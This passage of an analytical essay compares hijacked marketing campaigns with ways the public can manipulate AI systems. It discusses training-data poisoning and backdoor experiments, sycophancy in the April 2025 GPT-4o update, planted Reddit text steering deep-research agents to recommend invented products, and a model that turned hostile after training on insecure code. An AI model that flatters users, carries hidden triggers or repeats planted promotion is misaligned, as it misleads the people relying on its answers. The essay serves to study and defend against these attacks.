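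where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are numbers estimated from the experiments. If a were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. If a were 2, it would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smooth assumptions a should generally be 2, but in their experiments it was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In any case the damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls, so dilution works against a crowd that merely sends in rubbish. They did not measure backdoors, which may affect so few replies that average quality hardly changes.

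*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier cases where dilution also protected against targeted poisoning. In one study of preference feedback, attackers needed to control at least about five per cent of the data to plant a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. Their aim was broader than making a model write gibberish, which may be why they needed a larger share.

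Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make poisoning stronger. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it more powerful.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a copy of the same model can pick up habits from such data. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the model had written for other people without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

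In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link the German to either. It tends to choose the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German habit, leaving the name as the only thing that distinguishes the poisoned lists. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simplified formula for L, the share of the habit that appears in conversations containing the trigger:

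L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about three per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at three per cent.

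The formula explains the general pattern but not every result. One of the two models learned the habit without any clean data once it had enough poisoned examples. Very heavy dilution weakened the effect again.

A model also picked up a hidden habit from ordinary text, which is closer to public contributions than lists of numbers are. The researchers trained the model on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an outdated name. Adding 20,000 examples in which other people asked and the answer was a current name raised the share of Michael's questions that the model answered in a nineteenth-century manner from eight per cent to 72 per cent. The bird names came from a book, so the effect did not depend on one model passing a habit to another.

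The language experiments used only two small models, which the researchers fine-tuned on data they had constructed, so they don't show that clean data usually strengthens the effect of poisoned data. But given these results, a developer can't assume a suspicious batch is safe just because a model trained on it alone behaves normally.

### When honest ratings mislead a model

Ratings can also push a model in the wrong direction without any hostile users. That seems to be part of what happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users seem to have favored answers that agreed with them.

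Collecting more honest ratings would not have solved this. Suppose each user has a 55 per cent chance of preferring a flattering answer to a blunt one. If 101 people vote, the flattering answer wins about 84 per cent of the time, and if 1,001 vote, it wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Adding voters evens out random mistakes, but it also makes a shared preference more likely to win.

Before the release, several of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Results on its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers and released the model.

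That trial was a weak check on this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. If users liked flattery during training, they were likely to approve of it in the trial too.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system instructions to steer it away from flattery, which quickly reduced the problem. But the update had changed the model's weights, so OpenAI had to replace the model to remove the cause. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

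It is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it initially concluded that several changes may have contributed together. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The users had no shared target, and most of them probably did not know they were changing the model, so this was not a hijack, and a filter for hostile users would have removed no one.

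### What developers disclose about chats and ratings

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model, and to consider an early testing stage for volunteers. It did not promise to stop using ratings, which it said in its account of the episode are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

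Anthropic's 2025 terms let users decide whether their chats may train its models. Such policies matter for privacy, but outsiders can learn little from them about how easily a group could influence a model. To judge that, they would need to know how many ratings a company uses, how much weight the ratings carry and whether the company limits the number from one person. OpenAI's account includes none of this information, so outsiders can't tell from it whether 200 hostile ratings would make any difference.

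## Answers built on pages anyone can edit

People can change an AI system's answers by editing a page that it looks up, without using the system themselves. Such an edit can take effect within minutes, unlike poisoned training data. The company behind the system has chosen to rely on sites where almost anyone can write, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, but it has not invited anyone to contribute.

### The Whopper advert

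In April 2017 Burger King launched a 15-second television advert in which an actor dressed as an employee asked, "OK, Google. What is the Whopper burger?" The first two words wake Google Home speakers, so a speaker near the television would read out the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper, which gave Burger King extra advertising time.

BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia* reports that Burger King edited the article beforehand, on 4 April, adding phrases such as "America's favourite burger", which someone soon removed. Smallbones (2021), writing in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, traces a promotional list of ingredients to an account called Fermachado123, a name that resembles that of Burger King's marketing chief, Fernando Machado.

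Other people then edited the article too. One added cyanide to the ingredients, and another called the Whopper "the worst hamburger product" that the chain sold, according to the news agency AP. Burger King said it was not behind these changes and was trying to restore its own wording. Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017) traces the first such edit to journalists, who made it as an experiment before the advert came out. The speakers picked up their version within minutes.

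Google apparently stopped its speakers from responding to the advert, though it never confirmed this publicly. Burger King told the BBC that it bypassed the block by re-recording the question with a different intonation. Smallbones doubts that any customer heard the promotional text, and it is also unclear how many heard the version about cyanide.

The joke edits resemble the Walkers selfies, since people made them in public and wanted others to hear the result. But a hijack requires an invitation, and Burger King had not invited anyone to edit the article. The company was also the first to change the page for its own ends, and Wikipedia's editors condemned it for that in an open letter. Walkers could have checked each photograph in advance, but Burger King could check the article only until the advert aired, after which the answer depended on whoever had edited the page last.

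### An old joke about glue

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The technology news site 404 Media traced the advice to a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

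Nobody hijacked the system. The person who wrote the joke could not have been targeting a product that did not yet exist, and nobody had promoted the post to fool Google. The system failed because it accurately repeated a joke as if it were serious.

Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the episode, says that the summaries only show information backed up by top web results. This offers little protection when few pages address a question. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks a person should eat, and hardly any serious page discusses it. The AI Overview therefore drew on a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Google calls such a gap a data void. Obscure questions are the easiest to influence because a single page may have no competition.

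Google made more than a dozen changes, including showing less satire and limiting user-generated content in answers where it could mislead people. It also pointed out that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, so it doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong.

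9to5Google reports that people who later searched for how much glue to add to pizza were again given a recommendation, this time drawn from news articles about the original mistake. Deleting the Reddit post by then would not have been enough to prevent this.

### One question, many searches

An AI Overview is a short summary above a page of search results. A deep-research agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, keeps notes on what it finds and writes a report with citations. STORM, an openly available agent, looks at a subject from three perspectives and asks three rounds of questions from each. In Co-STORM, several AI agents search while they discuss the subject. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and searches for them.

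In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that, despite so much searching, the same few pages often came up repeatedly. They gave the three agents 176 questions in 11 topic groups, each containing many ways of asking for much the same thing, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or where to have brunch in Detroit. They chose topics where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results do not describe web searches in general.

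STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. User-generated pages from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, made up 18.7 per cent of the pages STORM retrieved, 16.7 per cent of Co-STORM's and 23.4 per cent of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages came from Reddit.

People who want to cancel an internet contract word their questions differently, but the questions lead to similar searches, and a long forum thread can match many of them. On that topic, STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages that each came up for at least two questions. The most frequent page in any group came up for 16 questions. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so one edit could affect both. Weight-loss supplements had the fewest recurring pages, at most one per agent, perhaps because health authorities dominate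 the search results.

This concentration of sources makes manipulation practical. Nobody can predict exactly how a user will phrase a question or which searches an agent will run, but someone can still influence the answers by editing a page that keeps coming up.

Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same questions, these pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4 per cent (three of 748) in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers could not see which pages either product read but did not cite, so these figures are only a lower limit on each product's exposure.

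### Thirteen words on a simulated web

To test what an edit could do, Zhang and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the search engine. The program added about 13 words to the short extract shown with a search result, but only when the result was a page they had chosen as a target. The added words promoted a product or company the researchers had invented. This method let them avoid posting false advice on the live web, which they considered unethical.

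They measured exposure, which is the share of runs in which the agent retrieved an altered page. They also measured the share of reports that cited such a page (the citation rate) and the share that named the invented product (the mention rate). Both rates can cover all runs or only the exposed ones, and they are naturally higher for exposed runs. The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per topic group.

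| Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation rate, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention rate, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation rate, exposed runs only | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention rate, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The overall mention rate is the share of runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page, multiplied by the mention rate in those runs. For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31 per cent. The range of 38 to 51 per cent that the researchers emphasise covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the page. Across all questions, one edit got the invented product into about a fifth to a third of the reports, or slightly more for STORM. With three altered pages per group, the overall rate rose to between 33 and 46 per cent.

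No report mentioned an invented product unless the agent had retrieved an altered page, so the added words must have caused the mentions. Citing an altered page is less serious than mentioning an invented product, because an agent may cite the page for something else it contains. In one report, an invented dating app was the top choice for divorced men over 50.

The agents differed partly because they select material differently. Co-STORM passed along every extract it retrieved, while OmniThink kept only the passages that most closely matched each section of its report and so lost some of the planted text. Results also varied by topic. Among exposed runs, STORM always named an invented roadside assistance company but never named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency, but each topic had only a few runs, so chance may explain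 some of the difference.

In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of promotion at the end. The promotion made up less than four per cent of all the text the agents retrieved. In exposed runs, Co-STORM still named the product in 52.5 per cent of its reports, STORM in 40.6 per cent and OmniThink in 29.7 per cent. As with votes and ratings, the large amount of other material did little to reduce the promotion's effect, because the rest of the thread did not contradict it.

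### How far the results reach

Some features of the experiment made manipulation easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose their target pages from records of the agents' earlier searches, while an outsider would have to estimate what those searches were. They also assumed that the planted text would stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, and did not test how much of it moderators would remove. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to rely on a single page's mention of a product.

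On the other hand, the researchers always put the text at the end of the extract or thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. Other people's votes might move a real comment nearer the top.

The researchers couldn't run the attack on Google's or OpenAI's agents without planting text on real websites. They cite a study by Riku Mochizuki and colleagues, which found that outsiders could easily change between 7 and 30 per cent of the sources cited by three commercial models. Commercial models therefore read such pages, but it is unknown how often an edit would affect their answers.

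### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can write. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight sites and ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions again. This shuts out anything planted on those sites, but not on smaller forums or hacked ordinary websites. Co-STORM did not look for replacement pages, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average report had two fewer citations.

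An automated grader gave the reports 4.26 out of 5, a very small drop from 4.30. The researchers still think blocking has a serious drawback, because it removes honest advice along with planted advice. They think the grader mainly measured how well the model wrote and largely missed the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible for a question about cancelling a contract, where former customers may know things the company does not advertise. But their measurements don't show it, and a developer could reasonably accept a 0.04-point drop for a safer report, at least on medical or financial questions.

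An agent could instead check each page before using it. Asking a language model to judge every user-generated extract would increase the number of calls to the model by seven to 11 per cent, and checking every page would increase it by 33 to 61 per cent. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how much planted text such a check would catch. A smaller detector would use less computing power, but it would need examples of planted and genuine posts to learn from, and no such collection exists. It might also reject posts from people who honestly recommend a product they like.

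The researchers also tested a check that requires less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. It catches some older attacks, which relied on garbled strings of words. Here, a filter for high perplexity would remove real forum posts and keep the advertising, because fluent advertising copy is easier to predict. Three similar detectors scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

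The remaining option is to examine the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean one on the same question and found them very similar, more so than clean reports on different questions from the same group. That comparison favours the manipulator, because reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Still, it shows that a check on overall similarity would miss one added recommendation in an otherwise ordinary report. The researchers did not test requiring a product to appear in two independent sources before an agent recommends it. That rule would have stopped a single planted comment, but also excluded a good restaurant that only one person had written about.

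### Forums that found themselves targeted

Companies already try to influence chatbots this way, a practice called answer engine optimisation. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper in May 2026, they learned that Reddit forums on medical supplements were dealing with planted promotion and had changed their moderation.

The Reddit forum r/biohackers has about 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May, its moderators stopped accepting new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, compounds that companies sell for health and fitness, often without official approval. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators said sellers were using the forum to reach AI search engines. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides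 and heavy use of AI. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, according to TechSpot.

Weekly threads give volunteers fewer places to watch. They also gather the discussion on fewer pages, which could make each page more likely to be used by an agent and more attractive to anyone trying to influence that agent. Ordinary members also lose the ability to start their own conversations about a treatment they are taking.

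The promotion can be hard to recognise. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports a moderator's account of a thread in which someone seemed to be asking for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After people replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had started the thread and used bots to write some of the comments.

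Zhang and colleagues responded with a further simulation, in which they used 460 questions from supplement forums and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that did not exist. It retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10 per cent of the total. This rate was well below that in the main experiment because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same pages.

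### One company publishes, another moderates

In the Walkers campaign, one company was clearly the host. When an AI agent repeats a comment planted on Reddit, Reddit invited the comment and an AI company put its name on the result, so neither fits the definition of a host by itself. The people who plant such comments want to sell something, so they are more like someone who rigs a vote to win a prize than like the Walkers pranksters.

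Forum moderators and AI companies each have only part of what they would need to stop people from manipulating an AI agent through forum comments. A moderator can read the whole thread, look at an author's earlier posts and delete a comment, but can't see which comments an agent has read or what it wrote afterwards. The AI company can see both and can have the agent ignore a page or a whole site, but it can't delete the comment and usually knows less about its author.

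Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to moderation on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. But the moderators' job was to keep a forum useful to its members. His colleague Tingwei Zhang pointed out that they can hardly forbid a restaurant recommendation because it might mislead an AI system. Members can also weigh a doubtful recommendation against the replies, while an agent's user may see only one sentence of it.

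Volunteers can miss a great deal, even in their own field. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

Reddit the company has far greater resources than its volunteers. It now uses its own AI against planted marketing, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that these tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20 per cent and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. These figures cover only what Reddit caught, and a plausible 13-word recommendation is the kind of comment it is most likely to miss.

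Reddit also has a financial reason to keep its pages trustworthy, since Google pays for access to them. 404 Media put the price at 60 million dollars. Unpaid moderators do much of the work that makes the pages valuable.

In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine, and that it may act against sites that try, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The threat is credible against a company that fills its own website with spam, but less useful against one that posts on Reddit, because Google would have to punish Reddit, a site it relies on, for the behaviour of a few users.

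Zhang thinks the problem belongs more to the AI companies, whose answers lose credibility, though he sees no easy fix. A regional court in Munich has taken a similar view of who is responsible for an answer. On 28 May 2026 it issued a preliminary injunction against Google, according to PPC Land, after AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. Connor (2026) explains in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges distinguished these summaries from ordinary search results and treated them as Google's own content.

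Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court rejected this. The company told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). By the court's reasoning, an AI company that summarises a forum is the publisher of the summary, even though it does not control the forum. The case concerned false statements about real businesses, which could sue to protect their reputations. A report that recommends an imaginary supplement defames nobody, so the injunction gives little guidance on what Google would owe a person who tried to find the supplement.

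## Whether the comparison between campaigns and AI systems holds

Marketing campaigns are a useful warning to AI developers only if the two are alike in the right ways. The case for learning from them is an argument by analogy:

1. Campaigns failed because of four features of the invitation. Anyone could take part, people could coordinate cheaply, the host's name was on the result, and an audience rewarded mischief.
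2. AI systems that take public input share these features.
3. No difference between campaigns and AI systems removes the failure.
4. AI systems will therefore fail in the same ways.

Arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and people typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well, Easwaran writes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book by the philosopher Paul Bartha.

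Counting similarities between campaigns and AI systems isn't enough to show that the comparison holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Those similarities are real, but they have little to do with whether anything lives there.

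The philosopher Mary Hesse required an argument from analogy to have a causal link between the features two things share and the further feature being inferred. She also required that the two things not be known to differ in anything essential to that link. Campaigns and chatbots both have logos and terms of service, but these don't help explain hijacks. Easy coordination is relevant because it explains how 401 people can outvote 10,000.

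### The campaigns nobody remembers

In January 2012 McDonald's promoted two hashtags, #McDStories and #MeetTheFarmers, on Twitter on the same day. People used #McDStories to complain about the food. One man said he had found a dirty plaster in his takeaway bag. ABC News' *'McDialysis? I'm Loving It!'* (2012) reports that #MeetTheFarmers ran for most of the day without trouble. Hardly anyone remembers it now, although marketers still cite #McDStories as a warning.

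Even the failure of #McDStories was small by some measures. McDonald's promoted the hashtag for less than two hours. In a statement reproduced in Marketing Mag's *McDonald’s Twitter promotion backfires as #McDStories is hijacked*, the company's Rick Wion said it made up two per cent of the 72,788 mentions of McDonald's that day. Within an hour of its withdrawal, conversations about it fell from a peak of 1,600 to a few dozen. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the other mentions were hostile. Wion called the episode a "small blip", but the Content Marketing Institute described the media attention over the following week as "ruthless and extremely negative".

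If journalists and researchers mostly write about failures, a collection of their cases can't show that the four features caused the failures, because some successful campaigns had the same features. In 2006 Frito-Lay asked the public for 30-second Doritos adverts to show during the Super Bowl, the most watched American television broadcast of the year. Thousands of people took part, and the public chose the winner from five finalists. The winning advert increased sales and won awards, according to *Crowdsourcing contests* (2023), an article from Iowa State University.

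The agencies estimate that roughly one per cent of entries are destructive and five per cent are merely unwanted. These figures don't settle the question either, because they don't show how many contests were ruined.

### What investors made of 508 contests

A fairer sample consists of campaigns chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. *When Do Marketing Ideation Crowdsourcing Contests Create Shareholder Value?* (Cao, Feng and Wiles, *Journal of Marketing*, 2024) covers 508 announcements of contests held between 2006 and 2019 for new products or for promotional material such as adverts and logos.

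The researchers used an event study, which compares how a share price moved around an announcement with how it would have been expected to move otherwise. They looked at the two days before and after each announcement, and left out contests where the company had other important news in that period, such as a merger or large layoffs.

Share prices rose by only 0.18 per cent on average, but for a company worth 10 billion dollars that is about 18 million dollars. Idiosyncratic risk also rose. An earlier event study, *When does crowdsourcing benefit firm stock market performance?*, found that a positive reaction depended on the value of the brand and the firm's investment opportunities.

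Professional entrants and public votes raised a contest's returns, as did a specific task, such as making a short video about one product. Contests for new products increased the risk, and so did broad tasks, such as suggesting how a brand could improve education and health care. Firms with stronger marketing departments earned higher returns, but their skill did not reduce the risk.

*The Impact of Crowdsourcing Contests on Investment Decisions* (2023), the researchers' own summary, also reports that crowd voting helped most when the firm had said it wanted to engage consumers. Investors seem to have cared whether the method suited the firm's stated purpose.

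These results count against a simple version of the first premise, that letting the public vote is the mistake, because investors preferred public votes. Hui Feng, one of the researchers, attributed the danger to combining a public vote with entries from anyone. She said that "bad or problematic entries can sometimes go viral because people think they're funny", and that the firm can then lose control.

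But the study can't show how often contests go wrong. Its measurements stop two days after the announcement, usually long before the public has chosen anything, so they reflect what investors expected. It also covers only contests run by publicly traded companies, which excludes the New York police, hashtags and chatbots.

The first premise holds in a weaker form. The four features make a hijack possible and explain how it happens, but most invitations with them probably end without one. That is less reassuring for an AI system than for a contest, because the AI system stays open longer. If the chance of a hijack were one per cent a month, a one-month contest would usually avoid one, but a chatbot open for five years would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one.

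### Which AI systems share the features

The second premise is false for many AI systems. Most people use an assistant in a conversation where nobody else sees the answer, there is no vote to win, and the model doesn't learn from their messages during the conversation.

Some of these conversations do reach a later model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on conversations from personal accounts unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* says that, by default, the company does not train on conversations from business and education accounts or from companies that build their own products on its models. A customer could still provoke a shop's chatbot built on OpenAI's models into insulting the shop and take a screenshot, but the exchange would not normally change what the model tells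 anyone else.

Even where a company collects ratings, the design of the buttons makes collective action awkward. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed its feedback features. They found that these features favoured quick, frequent, individual comments on the model's performance and discouraged group input or discussion among users. Their respondents were mostly young and the interface has changed since, but private thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons remain common.

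Cooper and Zafiroglu regard this as a fault because it gives the public little say in what the technology is for. It also means that anyone planning a hijack has no running total to watch and no audience. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it held its own contest, offering 500 dollars in credits for the best feedback on risks and harms. People submitted their entries through a form, so there was no public ranking in which a joke entry could rise.

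Chatbot users could still coordinate when the feedback buttons are private. The group that rigged the TIME poll organised itself away from TIME's website, and chatbot users could do the same, but they would have more trouble finding out whether their campaign was working. As *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) points out, developers typically update a deployed model only intermittently, using feedback on the answers it has already given. Users would be reacting to the model's words, and might wait months to see any effect.

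A few systems learn much faster. Cursor updates its coding model frequently, and for each update it gathers billions of tokens from programmers' use of the model. The ranking model in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) learns continuously from what its users do, and its servers receive an updated version every 10 minutes. Users can influence both systems, but neither gives a prankster an audience, because the contributions are ordinary actions that other people don't see.

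The table compares the main kinds of system.

| System | Can anyone contribute? | Is coordination cheap? | Is the company's name on the result? | Is there an audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | Yes | Yes, and the ranking shows progress | Yes | Yes, though it rewards a high rank rather than a joke |
| Chatbot that replies in public | Yes | Yes, people copy what worked | Yes | Yes |
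| Private assistant trained on chats or ratings | Yes | Yes, but the effect is hard to see | Yes | Only for screenshots |
| Coding or ranking model that learns from use | Any user | Yes, but contributions are hidden | Yes | Little |
| Search agent that reads forums | Yes, through the forum | Often unnecessary | Yes | Little |

Public leaderboards and chatbots that reply in public most resemble the old campaigns. Fleisig and colleagues name leaderboards such as LMArena, Artificial Analysis and DesignArena, and say the weaknesses they found apply to any ranking that uses the same formula and lets the public vote, write prompts or submit models.

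### Contributors who don't want an audience

The third premise is false if AI systems differ from campaigns in a way that prevents the same failure. The most obvious candidate is visibility, because a prankster needs other people to see the result, while someone who poisons an AI system usually needs it to go unnoticed.

Souly and colleagues' experiments assume an attacker who wants the backdoor to go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never produced the unwanted command on one set of ordinary requests, and did so at most 0.06 per cent of the time on another. They also matched the clean model on standard tests, so a developer checking the model's abilities would have found nothing wrong. People who conceal advertising in forum comments also have reason to avoid attention.

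Public laughter alerted Walkers to the murderers in its videos, but a company with a poisoned model may not find out until the damage is done. However, other people can't join a secret attack the way players did when they heard Darth Vader swear and tried to make him say something worse.

Hijacked campaigns and poisoned models differ in what causes the failure, as well as in how soon the host notices it. In the Walkers and Fortnite cases, the audience caused much of the failure. A few patient people can poison a model without an audience, so the history of pranks gives little idea of how often to expect poisoning.

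### Effects that last and spread

McDonald's got rid of most of the #McDStories conversation within an hour, but the effects of poisoning an AI model's training data can last much longer. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, summarises an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's pre-training data with four different aims. The attempts to make the model useless, change its beliefs and get it to reveal its instructions still had measurable effects after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The effect of the fourth attempt, to get it to obey harmful requests, did not last as well.

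The effects of poisoning don't always persist, though. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned two per cent of the 4,500 examples used to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Those 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor whose trigger worked more than 90 per cent of the time. A later round of training on clean preference data deactivated it.

That clean data also concerned harmful requests, so the later training may have worked because it covered the behaviour the attacker had changed. This would fit the weaker fourth result in the TrojAI report. But the same report describes other backdoors that survived safety training, especially in the largest models, so the explanation is at best incomplete. A poisoned model may recover by itself in the next round of training or may keep the fault for as long as it is used, and outsiders can't yet predict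 which.

Training can also change a model's answers on subjects that the contributors never mentioned. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). According to Nature Asia's summary in Japanese (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original. When it was asked for philosophical reflections, its responses included the claim that humans should be enslaved by AI.

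Training an AI model on narrow material can change its behavior widely, whereas an obscene name chosen for one drink in a naming contest doesn't change the names of the company's other drinks. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect also varies with the training material: models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommended harmful things. Some researchers question how reliably anyone has measured the effect.

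Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the model on flawed code. In a hijack, a group of users would have to produce the same effect through ratings mixed in with everyone else's, and the experiments don't show that this is possible. If it is, a developer who examined only the subject the group had targeted would miss part of the damage.

### Amusement, money and politics

Some people hijacked campaigns for more than fun, so motive does not neatly separate them from people who might attack AI systems for money or power. In December 2015 a branch of Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations held an awards dinner in Newcastle with the hashtag #PrideNE. About an hour and a half into the event, Islamic State propaganda appeared under the hashtag. The Next Web's *When user-generated content goes bad* (2016) reports that the organisers watched for 10 minutes and then abandoned it. The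 propagandists presumably wanted to reach the audience of a popular hashtag and had no interest in the event itself.

Still, profit is a stronger motive for manipulating AI systems than it was for hijacking campaigns. A higher place on a leaderboard can bring a company customers and investment, and a search agent's recommendation can sell a supplement. People with something to sell will persist longer than pranksters and can pay others to help. They will also tend to target obscure, profitable questions rather than famous brands, so past victims are a poor guide to future ones.

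Money also restrains manipulation. A seller stops when manipulation costs more than it earns, while some of the TIME group spent more than 40 hours typing distorted words just for a joke. Unlike an anonymous 4chan user, a company that rigs a leaderboard also has a reputation to lose if somebody exposes it.

### The weakest premise for each failure

The first premise is the weakest for captured votes. An AI leaderboard is as open as a naming contest, and a small group can win on either for the same arithmetical reasons. But the campaigns don't establish that such votes usually go wrong, since many ran without trouble and investors liked them. People have a stronger financial motive to manipulate a leaderboard, so manipulation could be more common there than it was in the marketing campaigns.

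When people make a campaign or an AI system say something in its host's name, the comparison between the two depends on the public seeing the output. The public does see the output of a chatbot that replies on a social network or in a popular game, so the comparison there is very close. It is weaker for most assistants because they answer in private, but users can still publish the replies, as a DPD customer did when he posted screenshots of his conversation with the company's chatbot.

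The comparison is least useful for systems that learn, because of the third premise. Poisoned training can stay hidden, persist and spread to other subjects. These differences change how the failure works, and the campaigns offer almost no examples of them. Even Tay, the usual example, mostly repeated what people told it to say. Experiments on models are the reason to worry about poisoned training, and that reason doesn't depend on the campaigns.

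The second premise also fails for edited sources, but for a different reason. The AI company didn't invite the edit, one person can make it without help, and a seller who makes one doesn't want people to notice it. The Whopper advert is a precedent for the mechanism, since the speakers read out whatever Wikipedia contained at the time. But it is a single case, and the people who edited that article wanted an audience.

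## Screening contributions and weighting contributors

A host can try to prevent a hijack by screening contributions with word filters, classifiers or human moderators. It can also judge the contributors by checking their past behaviour, checking whether an entry has support from more than one camp, or choosing who takes part. All of these measures make the invitation less open, and some turn away people the host wanted to hear from.

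### A filter that looked for swear words

In December 2012 Starbucks, which was sponsoring the ice rink at London's Natural History Museum, asked people to tweet with the hashtag #SpreadTheCheer and showed the tweets on a giant screen. The company was already facing protests over how little British corporation tax it had paid. According to *Starbucks #spreadthecheer campaign backfires as tax protesters inundate feed with complaints* (Faull, 2012), the filtering system crashed and critics' tweets flooded the screen.

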